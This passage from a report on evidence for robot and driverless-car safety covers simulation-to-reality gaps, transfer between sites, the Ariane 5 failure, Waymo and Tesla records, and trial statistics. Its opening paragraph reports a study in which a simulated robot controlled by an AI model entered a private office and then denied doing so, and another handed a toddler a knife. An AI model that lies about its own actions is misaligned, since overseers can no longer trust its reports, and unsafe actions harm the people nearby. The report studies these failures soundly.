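Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found a much larger difference between text and simulation. They gave five recent Claude models six everyday situations, first as text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models almost always acted safely and honestly. In simulation, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 entered a private office and then denied it, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. The models often failed to understand their surroundings in simulation,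 whereas the text version had described the surroundings to them.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues built these situations to bring out failures, and they warn that the rates do not reflect how often such failures would happen in reality. The simulator still exposed failures that the text answers did not, which is a clear reason not to infer a robot's safety from good answers in text. Inferring it from simulation also calls for some caution, because a real robot adds incomplete depth readings, late commands and people who do unexpected things, and these may expose failures that the simulator did not.

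### Evidence labels in ETA

Chen and colleagues gave their robot the lowest of their labels for physical evidence, although it worked and their simulated results were good. Their software lets a language model look at the scene, choose one action, and look again before choosing the next. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 117 of 130 tasks (90%) in a simulated benchmark called LIBERO within five attempts.

That figure counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds. Sol solved 92 tasks, or 71%, on the first attempt. The five-attempt figure reasonably measures what the model can do, but it is a poor guide to reliability because a robot that drops four cartons and shelves the fifth still counts as having solved the task. An earlier configuration, with more tools and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna model, succeeded in only 56 of 400 single attempts, so the simulated result also depends heavily on the model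 and tools.

For the real arm, Chen and colleagues use three labels:

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Interface integration | The code that connects the software to the robot and cameras exists |
| Primitive validation | Single actions, such as moving or gripping, work on the hardware |
| Task validation | The robot completes whole tasks on the hardware |

Chen and colleagues state that success in simulation does not automatically raise any of these levels, and they keep their own robot at interface integration despite having video recordings of it. One recording shows the arm picking up a sponge and putting it on a tray. Another shows it grasping and carrying a bell pepper, but the camera angle does not show whether the pepper ended up in the basket. They present both as demonstrations, because selected recordings do not show how many attempts were made and so cannot give a success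 rate.

To claim a higher assurance level, they would need a record of every trial in order, including each human intervention and safety stop, along with video, calibration results, and a test of the emergency stop. They plan to count any trial with an intervention or safety stop as a failure.

These labels are close to the strict version of the rule. Chen and colleagues recommend testing the control loop in simulation before running low-speed trials on the robot in a restricted space. Simulation results help developers decide whether the robot is ready for a physical test, but they do not count as results of that test. The labels also do not grade safety. A robot could reach task validation by completing many tasks in an empty room, and Chen and colleagues call for a separate risk assessment before it shares a space with people.

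### The evidence behind published safety claims

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to April 2026 on the safety of robots that handle objects over many steps. It sorts the evidence for each line of work's safety claims into three kinds. A formal guarantee is a proof that holds under stated assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. Statistical evidence estimates how often something goes wrong and states the uncertainty of that estimate. Empirical evidence shows that a method reduced unsafe behaviour in particular experiments, without a guarantee for other conditions.

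They found the least evidence in the areas where the Leeds company would most need it. Formal support was weak for long tasks with a lot of physical contact, partly because a proof needs an accurate model of the contact. Evidence was limited for methods that make the policy itself choose safer movements, rather than check its plan beforehand or monitor the robot as it moves. Methods that make a robot stop or ask for help when it is unsure were still immature, and few benchmarks measured how safely robots handle objects.

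Kim and colleagues also do not count a higher task success rate as safety evidence unless someone has linked it to a reduction in a hazard. Suppose a robot picks up a glass with too much force, cracks it slightly and puts it in the right place. The robot has completed the task, but the glass may break in the next person's hand. Some existing tests check whether a plan looks safe, others check whether the robot finished without breaking a rule, and others measure how well it recovered or how hard it pressed. A robot that scores well on one of these tests may never have taken the others.

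Kim and colleagues say more research is needed on whether safety carries over from simulation to reality. PolaRiS and SureSim, the paired studies described above, compare how often robots complete tasks in simulation and in reality, but neither tests whether a simulator predicts how often robots hurt someone.

### Rare and dangerous situations

Defenders of simulation can argue that the worst cases can't be tested any other way. It would be wrong to push a worker into the path of a moving arm to see whether it stops, and even harmless real trials would take too long. Showing with 95% confidence that a dangerous contact happens in fewer than one pick in a million would require about three million picks without one. At one pick a minute, day and night, that would take almost six years. A simulator can run three million picks in parallel and include a fallen worker in every one.

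This is a good reason to run the simulations, but it does not make their results accurate. The correction that worked for ordinary success rates helps little here. Suppose the company runs 50 paired scenarios and sees no dangerous contact in the simulator or on the real robot. The results match every time, but the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that they differ in fewer than about 6% of scenarios. If the simulator then shows one dangerous contact in a million runs, the real rate could still be thousands of times higher.

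The company also needs to know how often the dangerous situation arises. Suppose the simulated arm strikes a fallen worker in 2 of every 1,000 falls. If somebody in Leeds falls into its path once a year, it will strike someone once in 500 years on average, but if somebody falls every month, it will do so once in about 42 years. Only records of people in the warehouse can show which figure is closer. Badithela and colleagues raise the same difficulty with earlier work on self-driving cars, in which researchers simulated dangerous cases more often than they occur and then gave them less weight in the result. An error in the assumed frequencies carries through to the final safety figure.

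The company can do better by comparing measured stopping distances with the simulator's predictions instead of counting accidents. It could drop a dummy into the path of the real arm 30 times, from different directions, and measure how far the arm travels before it stops. Suppose the simulator predicts at most 120 millimetres, the measured distances are all within 10 millimetres of the predictions, and the gap to the worker is 200 millimetres. These trials are far more informative than 30 reports that nothing was hit, because they show how much room is left. Under the moderate version of the rule, the company could then use simulation for falls at angles and speeds between those it tested, but not for a wet floor or a worn brake, which may change the stopping distance in ways the trials did not cover.

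Simulated failures need less support than simulated successes. If the simulated arm keeps hitting a worker who has fallen behind a stack of cartons, the company can recreate the scene with the dummy and check whether the real sensor has the same blind spot. The simulator only has to be accurate enough to suggest a useful test. Even the strict version of the rule restricts only what can raise a level, so an assessor can still lower the level or delay the opening because of a simulated failure until someone has checked it.

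The moderate and strict versions differ on hazards that nobody can reproduce, even with a dummy, such as several people rushing past the arm during a fire. Under the moderate version, an assessor might give some credit to a simulation whose stopping distances and sensor readings have each matched real tests, while treating the simulated crowd as a guess. Under the strict version, even a very good simulation can't support a claim about the hazard, so the company would have to leave the hazard out of its claim or change the site so that the arm loses power as soon as the fire alarm sounds.

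## Evidence from another robot, site or software version

The identical arm in Rotterdam has a record of two years without an injury. Unlike a simulation result, this record comes from a real machine working among cartons, dust and people. But it covers only one warehouse, and the Leeds warehouse may differ in ways that affect safety.

### What can differ between two deployments

| What differs | Example in Leeds | How it can break the inference |
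|---|---|---|
| Body | Newer motors, or a slightly different calibration | The same command moves the arm differently |
| Tools | A suction cup instead of fingers | Contact forces change, and a longer tool reaches further |
| Site | Narrower aisles, dimmer lights, a slower network | The arm detects people later or stops later |
| Task mix | More work near people | Hard situations come up more often |
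| Software | An updated model | The arm makes different mistakes in the same situation |
| Supervision | One person watching ten arms instead of one | Errors that somebody used to catch become accidents |

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes a way for 96 robots to learn from each other's work, notes that even robots of the same model can vary in hardware, calibration and how they carry out commands. A new body or controller makes a bigger difference. According to *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), the same command may then produce a different motion, and a small mismatch can decide whether a robot succeeds at a task with a lot of contact.

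Differences in supervision are easy to miss because performance figures often leave out the people involved. Ando describes robots that depend on a trained engineer who keeps restarting them, or on an operator who rewords instructions after the robot misunderstands. If the Rotterdam arm's record depends partly on someone like this, it may not hold in Leeds, where nobody does that job.

Ando uses the term "site envelope" for all the conditions within which a robot's actions remain valid at a site. These include the space, lighting and obstacles that an operational design domain would cover, as well as workflow rules, network quality, crowding, permissions and the limits of the model's understanding. The robot has to stay within spatial, operational and cognitive boundaries at the same time. For example, a hospital delivery robot may be in a corridor on its map but outside its site envelope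 because the lifts are overloaded. An arm may be strong enough to pick up an object but outside its envelope because its model can't distinguish a prohibited item from an ordinary one. The envelope also changes over time, so a warehouse may have a different one on a quiet Monday than in the week before Christmas.

Ando proposes a site-transfer phase to test whether a robot can cope with a new envelope. After a pilot at a single site, testers would move the robot to a second site and measure whether it still works away from the place its engineers customised for it. Ando has no results from such a phase, but asks researchers who skip it to say so. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark that uses low-cost physical arms, includes such a disclosure. Each of its tasks ran on only one robot station, and it lists reproducibility on a second as an unanswered question.

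### How the mix of situations changes the failure rate

A good record may not carry over even if the robot behaves in exactly the same way at both sites. Suppose the arm meets several kinds of situation. A share pᵢ of its runs in Rotterdam falls into situation i, and a share qᵢ of its runs in Leeds. At either site, it fails in a fraction fᵢ of those runs. The overall failure rates are

Rotterdam rate = Σ pᵢfᵢ

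Leeds rate = Σ qᵢfᵢ.

Multiplying and dividing each term of the Leeds sum by pᵢ gives

Leeds rate = Σ (qᵢ/pᵢ) × pᵢfᵢ ≤ max(qᵢ/pᵢ) × Rotterdam rate.

The Leeds rate is therefore at most the Rotterdam rate multiplied by the largest ratio q/p. It reaches that limit only if every failure happens in the situation whose share grows by the largest factor.

For example, suppose the arm fails once in 100,000 runs along clear aisles and once in 1,000 runs along aisles shared with people.

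| Situation | Failure rate | Share in Rotterdam | Share in Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 60% |
| Aisle shared with people | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 40% |
| All runs | | about 1 failure in 50,000 | about 1 failure in 2,500 |

The arm fails about 20 times as often in Leeds as in Rotterdam, with the same hardware, software and skill. The largest ratio is 40% / 1% = 40, so the limit on the increase is about twice the actual increase. Staff in Rotterdam might not know that shared aisles are a problem, because a failure in one occurs only once in 100,000 runs overall.

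*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand for systems with different operational and test profiles* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) shows what an engineer can still claim from tests when the system meets a different mix of demands in use. The inequality above gives a simple version of such a claim. If the Rotterdam arm completes 300,000 runs without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that it fails there less than once in 100,000 runs. For Leeds, the company must multiply that rate by 40, so it can claim only that the arm fails less than once in 2,500 runs. To claim one in 100,000 for Leeds, it would need 12 million failure-free runs in Rotterdam.

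The limit no longer applies if Leeds has a situation that never occurs in Rotterdam. Suppose 2% of the Leeds runs cross a loading ramp and the Rotterdam warehouse has no ramp, so p is zero and q/p is undefined. The arm could fail on every ramp run, adding one failure per 50 Leeds runs, and another ten years of runs in Rotterdam would not make this less likely.

The inequality also assumes that f is the same at both sites. A new gripper or model could change every failure rate, and the Rotterdam record alone gives no limit on how much. If tests of the new configuration showed that no rate more than doubled, the company could use twice the original limit.

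An assessor might miss a change in f because two different situations have the same name. "Aisle shared with people" could mean one trained colleague in Rotterdam and a group of temporary staff in Leeds. Splitting this category into narrower situations helps, but it leaves fewer runs in each one, and with enough splitting no situation in Leeds matches one from Rotterdam.

### Which differences need a correction

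The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general theory of when a result from one population holds in another, which they call transportability. In *External Validity* (2014), they describe a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the analyst can weight the Los Angeles effect for each age group by that group's share of the New York population. This is the same calculation as Σqf, with the failure rates taken from the old site and the shares from the new one.

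Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each place where the two populations may differ. The diagram shows whether the old data can be used to answer the question and, if so, which new measurements the analyst needs. The analyst cannot determine this from the data alone, because the right correction depends on why the populations differ.

Suppose the Rotterdam arm fails more often at night. Leeds runs more night shifts, so an assessor might raise the failure rate predicted for Leeds. But if the Rotterdam failures come from dim aisles and Leeds keeps its lights on all night, raising the rate makes the prediction worse. In that case, the assessor should compare light levels instead of hours. If nobody knows why the night runs fail, the assessor has no sound way to choose between correcting for hours and correcting for light.

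Under the theory, the moderate version of the rule means that transfer evidence has to support the assumption that certain failure rates are the same at both sites, and supply the new site's shares. The weakness of this approach is that the diagram will leave out any difference that the people drawing it didn't think of.

### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to software that had worked well on Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

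The software ran in the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. One of its functions aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let this function continue for about 40 seconds into the flight, which allowed them to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but its engineers kept the function. The board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

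The function converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value had stayed within this limit on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the value became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

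Horizontal velocities this high did not occur on Ariane 4 but were certain to occur on Ariane 5, so more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault.

Engineers had identified seven values that could overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or a large margin would keep them in range. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the unit's specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory.

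The supplier could have revealed the fault on the ground by feeding the unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight, but nobody ran that test. In simulations of the whole rocket, engineers replaced the real units with simulated ones, partly because they considered the real units already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the actual software with Ariane 5 trajectory data, and it failed as it had in flight.

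Following either version of the rule would have cost much less than losing the rocket. The strict version would have required the missing test, since the Ariane 4 record would not have counted. The moderate version would have required engineers to compare the conditions on the two rockets before using that record, and comparing early horizontal velocities would have been enough to alert them to the problem.

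### Robot policies in changed scenes

Learned robot policies can fail after much smaller changes than a new trajectory. Many of the tests that show this use LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that Chen and colleagues used for ETA. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests policies on the tasks they trained on, with only slight changes to objects' starting positions, so a policy can score highly by memorising movements.

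Three vision-language-action models that had all scored above 90% on the standard benchmark were tested again after changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions, the task or the surroundings. When the objects were moved more than a small distance, OpenVLA and π₀ failed every time. The newer π₀.₅ tolerated about twice that distance before its success rate also fell to zero. In one scene, a model that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket picked up a can of soup that stood where the bottle had been. When the bottle was removed, the model closed its gripper on empty air. It also carried out the usual movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

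Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing seven things one at a time. Results for three of the models show how much the type of change matters.

| Change | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Camera view | 15.8% | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 43.7% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 72.3% |
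| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% |

A slightly different camera angle affects these models far more than different walls do. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same pattern across earlier benchmarks. A person comparing two warehouses would probably notice the walls first, so an assessor can't judge how similar two sites are by looking around them, and has to find out which differences affect the particular model. The effect of a difference can also depend on a single part of the robot. Removing the wrist camera lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by less than two points in the original scenes and by 43 points when the outside camera moved.

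Newer models are much more robust. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that succeeds in 98.2% of the original LIBERO tests and 87.8% of the LIBERO-Plus tests. When the starting pose is changed, it succeeds 96.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for π₀. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus for another recent model, ABot-M0, which had no additional training for the changed scenes. A new software version can therefore make evidence of a weakness out of date, as well as evidence of a strength.

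The remaining drop in success rate is a large relative increase in failures. ΔWAM fails in 1.8% of the original tests and 12.2% of the changed ones, nearly seven times as often. ABot-M0 fails about six times as often in the changed tests as in the original ones. These multipliers depend on how severe the changes are, so they don't predict what would happen in Leeds.

Robot control programs written by a language model can fail in other ways. In *SEAR* (2026), programs from Claude Opus that had practised on LIBERO succeeded in 94.4% of standard tests, 66.0% of tests with hardware faults and 47.7% of tests with changed scenes. The programs looked for the object again before each movement, which let them correct some hardware faults but did not help if the camera had moved. On a real robot, the success rate was higher during practice than in later tests. The robot reset the scene itself during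 practice, and it rarely created starting positions as hard as the ones a human operator set up. An operator who takes a success rate from a robot's own practice log could overestimate the robot's performance in the same way.

All the LIBERO results come from simulation, but they give an assessor a good reason to check camera positions and starting poses before accepting a record from another site.

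### Physical tests on different bodies and sites

The largest physical comparison so far ran for 41 days in September and October 2026. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, tested eight AI systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They used a cheap single arm called the SO-101, a Franka research arm, a pair of YAM arms and a Unitree G1 humanoid.

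In one part of the study, they trained five vision-language-action models separately for each body, using 100 human demonstrations per task. Each body had five tasks, and they ran 25 trials of each. The average success rates were as follows.

| Model | SO-101 | Franka | Two YAM arms | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| π₀.₅ | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
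| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

A buyer who chose GR00T for its results on the SO-101 would have been badly disappointed by its performance on the YAM arms. In a YAM task involving a microwave, the testers stopped GR00T after nine trials for safety reasons. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the tasks and surroundings changed along with the robot's body, so the table does not isolate the effect of the body. But a company that buys a different robot often changes its tasks and surroundings too, so it would face the combined effect.

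In the same study, π₀.₅ ranked last of the five models on the Franka arm before the task-specific training and first afterwards. The two rankings used different tasks and measures, so training may not account for the whole change. Even so, they show that a result for "π₀.₅" means little without the exact version and test conditions.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of site matters by repeatedly splitting the sites into random halves and ranking the systems separately in each. On the Franka and YAM arms, the two rankings put about 85% of the pairs of systems in the same order. On the SO-101, the figure was only 59%, when chance would give about 50%. A developer with SO-101 results from half of the sites would have had little basis for predicting which of two systems would do better in the other half.

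*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, gives a formula for this problem. It reports 568 trials in two laboratories, where robots opened doors and drawers in IKEA shelves. A computer chose each shelf's arrangement at random. One laboratory used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and the other used Stretch, a wheeled robot.

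Suppose testers try each task J times on each of K arrangements. The variance of the average success rate is

(σ² + B/J) / K,

where σ² measures how much the robot's true success rate varies between arrangements, and B measures the luck involved in single attempts. Making more attempts on the same arrangements reduces only B/J. To reduce the effect of σ², the testers need more arrangements.

Spot opened 65% of the drawers in one small group of arrangements and 100% in another. Spot was better than Stretch overall, but Stretch scored 70.7% in one of its groups, so comparing that group with Spot's 65% group would have wrongly ranked Stretch higher.

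The same formula applies with warehouses in place of shelf arrangements. The Rotterdam record covers two years and perhaps a million picks, but only one warehouse, so K is 1. Suppose success rates vary between warehouses with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even if the company knew the Rotterdam rate exactly, the rate in a second, randomly chosen warehouse could easily differ from it by 28 points in either direction. After 16 warehouses, the company would know the average to within about 5 points, but any particular new warehouse could still be about 20 points away from it. Testing more sites gives a better estimate of how much sites vary, which a single site cannot provide, but it does not replace a test in Leeds.

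### Miles driven with a human supervisor

Developers of driverless cars usually test them first with a person who can take over. The same software may drive in both cases, so it is tempting to count the supervised miles as evidence for driverless operation. But a supervised car crashes only if the software makes a dangerous error and the person fails to correct it. If e is the rate of such errors and c is the share that the person catches, then

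supervised crash rate = e × (1 − c).

Suppose a supervised fleet crashes once in a million miles, and every dangerous error causes a crash unless a supervisor catches it. Without supervisors, the same cars would crash once in 100,000 miles if the supervisors had been catching 90% of dangerous errors, and once in 10,000 miles if they had been catching 99%. The driverless crash rate therefore cannot be worked out from the supervised rate alone.

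Supervised miles are more useful if the company records every intervention and estimates what would have happened without it, since some interventions prevent a crash and others are merely cautious. Supervisors can also cause crashes by taking over at a bad moment. But a supervised crash that was clearly the software's fault counts directly against the driverless claim.

Tesla's robotaxi service illustrates these problems. In July 2026 the company said its cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By early September the total had passed one million (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In October, Tesla reported 3.11 million driverless miles since January without an injury. That figure excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board or in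 test cars with steering wheels, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

Leaving out those miles is right for a driverless claim. If the count is complete, Tesla can say with 95% confidence that its driverless cars injure someone less than about once per million miles on the routes and at the speeds they have been driving. But UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, citing the electric-vehicle site Electrek, reports that those routes are mostly in limited, low-speed areas without highways. Among 43 robotaxi crash reports filed with NHTSA, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph.

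Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, has separate crash records in service and in testing. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight crashes within two months of its public launch. Four happened in the Austin robotaxi service, at 5 mph or less and without injuries, though one of those cars had a monitor on board. The other four involved test cars with a driver at the wheel. One hit another car on a Philadelphia highway at 53 mph, and two others caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld its written accounts of the four test-car crashes as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the software, the test driver or someone else was at fault.

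| Record | Who can step in | Where the cars drive | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi miles without a monitor | A remote operator | Mostly limited, low-speed areas | How the cars would do on highways |
| Cybercab test miles | A driver at the wheel | Highways and other roads | What would have happened without the driver |

Suppose Tesla wanted to claim that the Cybercab is safe on highways without a driver. The robotaxi record includes no highway miles, so their share p is zero and the record gives no limit. The test record includes highway miles, but with a driver present. Combining the two records does not help, because neither contains driverless highway miles.

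Even the robotaxi record involves some supervision. In five of the Tesla crashes reported to NHTSA, a remote operator had taken control before the collision, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. All five happened at low speed, and in one the operator drove into a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how risky remote driving is or how many difficult situations the operators resolve without a crash. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff had not driven its cars and only gave suggestions, which the software could reject. A mile without anyone in the car can therefore depend on people in different ways at the two companies.

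Tesla customers who use its driver-assistance software provide a much larger supervised record. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article critical of the company, reports that crashes with deployed airbags rose by 186% in a year on city and other non-highway roads, and by 160% on highways. Non-highway driving, which is harder for the software, grew from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's safety reports. By the inequality derived above, this shift could raise crashes per mile by at most 17% (42 / 36 ≈ 1.17) if the rate on each type of road stayed the same. The rest of the rise must have other causes, such as more miles, harder driving within each road type, changed software or fuller reporting. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles, but the two road types are too broad to show why.

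### What can carry over

The opposing argument is that ignoring old evidence is wasteful. If every new site had to start with no evidence, a company that had run its robots in 500 warehouses would get no more credit at the next one than a newcomer. Shared software also gives a fleet an advantage that human workers lack, because engineers can correct an error at one site and send the correction to all the others. Later sites may therefore be safer than the early record suggests.

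Results can carry over from one site to another when people control the differences between them. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test station that other laboratories can build for about $1,050. It puts an SO-101 arm inside a photographic light box, and users align the cameras and objects by laying a reference image over the live picture. A calibration procedure makes the same command produce the same joint angles on different arms. The paper reports consistent results from independently built stations, but this approach depends on copying the conditions that affect the results. A warehouse operator can do that for a camera mount but not for the behaviour of staff.

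*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) provides a tougher test because the sites were not copies of one another. Its developers sent their trained policy and test instructions to groups at Hello Robot, UCLA and Ai2, whose results broadly matched the developers' own, including across different robots. This is good evidence that the policy's ability to pick up objects transfers to other sites and robots, but it is not evidence of safety around people.

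*Learning from Fleet Experience* trained policies on data from a fleet of AgiBot G2 robots for tasks such as folding clothes and assembling a stool, then tested them on two robots that had supplied none of the data. Each robot ran 60 trials of each task without human help. Holding robots back in this way shows whether the learning carries over to other robots of the same model. A company could also hold back whole sites to find out whether it carries over to new places.

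The Leeds company can also use the Rotterdam evidence to decide what to retest. Suppose the Rotterdam arm has completed a million runs without a failure, 990,000 in clear aisles and 10,000 in shared ones. In Leeds, 60% of runs are in clear aisles and 40% in shared ones. If each type of aisle has the same failure rate at both sites, the Rotterdam runs support a claim of less than about one failure in 8,000 runs in Leeds. The claim is limited mainly by the small number of runs in shared aisles. If the company adds 90,000 failure-free runs in the shared aisles in Leeds, it can claim less than about one failure in 83,000 runs. Without the Rotterdam evidence, it would need 250,000 failure-free runs in Leeds to support the same claim.

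| Version of the rule | Runs needed in Leeds | What the company has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 250,000 | That the test runs follow the Leeds mix |
| Moderate | 90,000 | The Leeds mix, and that clear aisles are no riskier there than in Rotterdam |

The moderate version saves almost two-thirds of the work, but the claim then depends on the clear aisles being alike. The company could check the floor, lighting, camera positions and software version, and run fewer trials to look for a large difference, though these would not prove that the failure rates are equal. It could plan retesting after a software update the same way, provided engineers know which behaviour the update could have affected.

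### Waymo in new cities

Waymo has tried to carry evidence from one city to another on a larger scale than any robot study. It offered driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles before opening its service to the public in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. It brought its sensors, its software and the lessons of many millions of miles to the new cities, so it did not have to start from scratch on ordinary skills such as staying in a lane, following traffic and yielding to pedestrians.

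Waymo still does new work in each city. It maps the streets, drives with trained specialists behind the wheel, and carries its own employees before members of the public. In November 2025 the company described how it compares the software's driving in a new city with an established baseline and looks for local peculiarities. This is close to Ando's site-transfer phase, and to the moderate version of the rule, because Waymo bases its expectations on the old record and tests them with local driving. Where permits are tied to places, a company may have to take some of these steps separately in each city.

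Incidents with school buses showed a gap in this process. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus extends its stop sign and flashes its red lights. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The Austin school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. Five were in November, after Waymo said it had changed the software to fix the problem. In December, the company recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars.

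By July 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million miles without a person at the wheel. That record was useful evidence about common types of crash, but encounters with stopped school buses made up a tiny share of it. The flaw that led cars to pass these buses illegally may not have been specific to Austin or Atlanta, since the recall covered cars in other cities too, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so the district could count violations that might have gone unnoticed in Waymo's earlier cities.

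## Evidence from the deployed system itself

In Leeds, a record of the installed arm working in its own two aisles is equivalent to the evidence from Austin's bus cameras. Both versions of the rule accept such records. An assessor still has to decide how much of this evidence a claim needs, whether it came from the right configuration, and whether a record without incidents shows that the arm is safe or only that little happened that month.

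### Tests, injected faults, pilots and records

The company can start with physical tests of the exact configuration, such as having the arm pick real cartons while an instrumented dummy reaches into its path. These tests show how the arm behaves when everything works. To see how it responds when something breaks, engineers use fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests faults such as biased sensors, wrong timestamps, slow processing, weakened motors, lost network connections, low power, overheating and software crashes. The engineers should record whether the arm detected the fault, contained it and fell back to a safe state. They should also count causes of failure rather than trials, because fifty trials with slightly different camera glare cover only one cause.

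A limited pilot tests the system under conditions that engineers can't easily stage, such as staff who are tired, bored or in a hurry. The company restricts the hours, tasks and people involved, and keeps someone watching. Once the pilot ends, operating records become the main source of new evidence. Only long use reveals gradual changes such as sensor drift, worn parts and staff who grow careless around the robot arm.

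The pilot should test the supervisor too, since an emergency button is of little use to someone who can't see the arm or reach the button in time. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposed benchmark for how well people can control, update and audit robots, suggests measuring the delay between a robot's request for help and the person's intervention. If one person in Leeds will watch ten arms, the company should measure that delay while the person is watching all ten.

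### The safe-success rate

An arm can complete a pick and still endanger someone on the way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore sorts trials into four outcomes:

- Safe success: the carton reaches the shelf and nothing unacceptable happens.
- Safe failure: the arm stops or gives up without endangering anyone.
- Unsafe success: the carton reaches the shelf, but the arm swings past a worker's head at full speed.
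- Unsafe failure: the arm drops the carton on a worker's foot.

The safe-success rate is

SSR = number of safe successes / number of trials.

The company has to define "unacceptable" before the trials begin, for instance as any contact above a stated force. Otherwise it could reclassify a bad result as acceptable.

Suppose the company compares two arms over 1,000 picks each.

| Outcome | Arm A | Arm B |
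|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 930 | 900 |
| Safe failure | 50 | 100 |
| Unsafe success | 18 | 0 |
| Unsafe failure | 2 | 0 |
| Task success rate | 94.8% | 90% |
| Safe-success rate | 93% | 90% |
| Picks with a violation | 2% | 0% |

Arm A has the higher safe-success rate, although 20 of its picks involved a violation and none of arm B's did. The rate treats safe and unsafe failures alike, so it can't measure safety by itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends reading it alongside the four counts and reporting the severity of violations, so that a light touch doesn't count as much as a crushing blow. It also divides safe failures into justified and unnecessary stops, so that excessive caution shows up in the results. For a claim about injuries, the assessor should look first at the share of picks with a violation.

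### Checking that the tested arm is the arm in use

Good test results don't show how the arm performs in daily work if it now runs different software. One of the six common claims that Zhao examines is "The deployed agent is the one we documented." To support it, an auditor takes the identifiers for the model, its tool definitions and each control, such as an approval step, from records of actual runs and compares them with the versions that are supposed to be in force. A configuration file isn't enough, because it shows what an agent could do rather than what it did.

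The Leeds company could log a fingerprint of the model file at the start of each shift, along with the controller settings, the speed limits and the floor scanner's warning zones. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. It can't reveal a worn gripper pad or a camera that somebody has knocked, so staff also need to inspect the hardware and repeat a short calibration test.

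The logs may be incomplete even if digital signatures show that nobody altered them. An auditor could therefore compare the arm's list of emergency stops with the floor scanner's log and the first-aid book.

### Counting failure-free trials

Suppose the company claims that its arm makes fewer than one unacceptable contact per 1,000 picks. If the true rate is p and the picks are independent, the chance of n picks without a contact is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can rule out a given rate with 95% confidence if an arm with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run. The number of picks it needs is therefore

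n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Srivastava gives the results for three common thresholds.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
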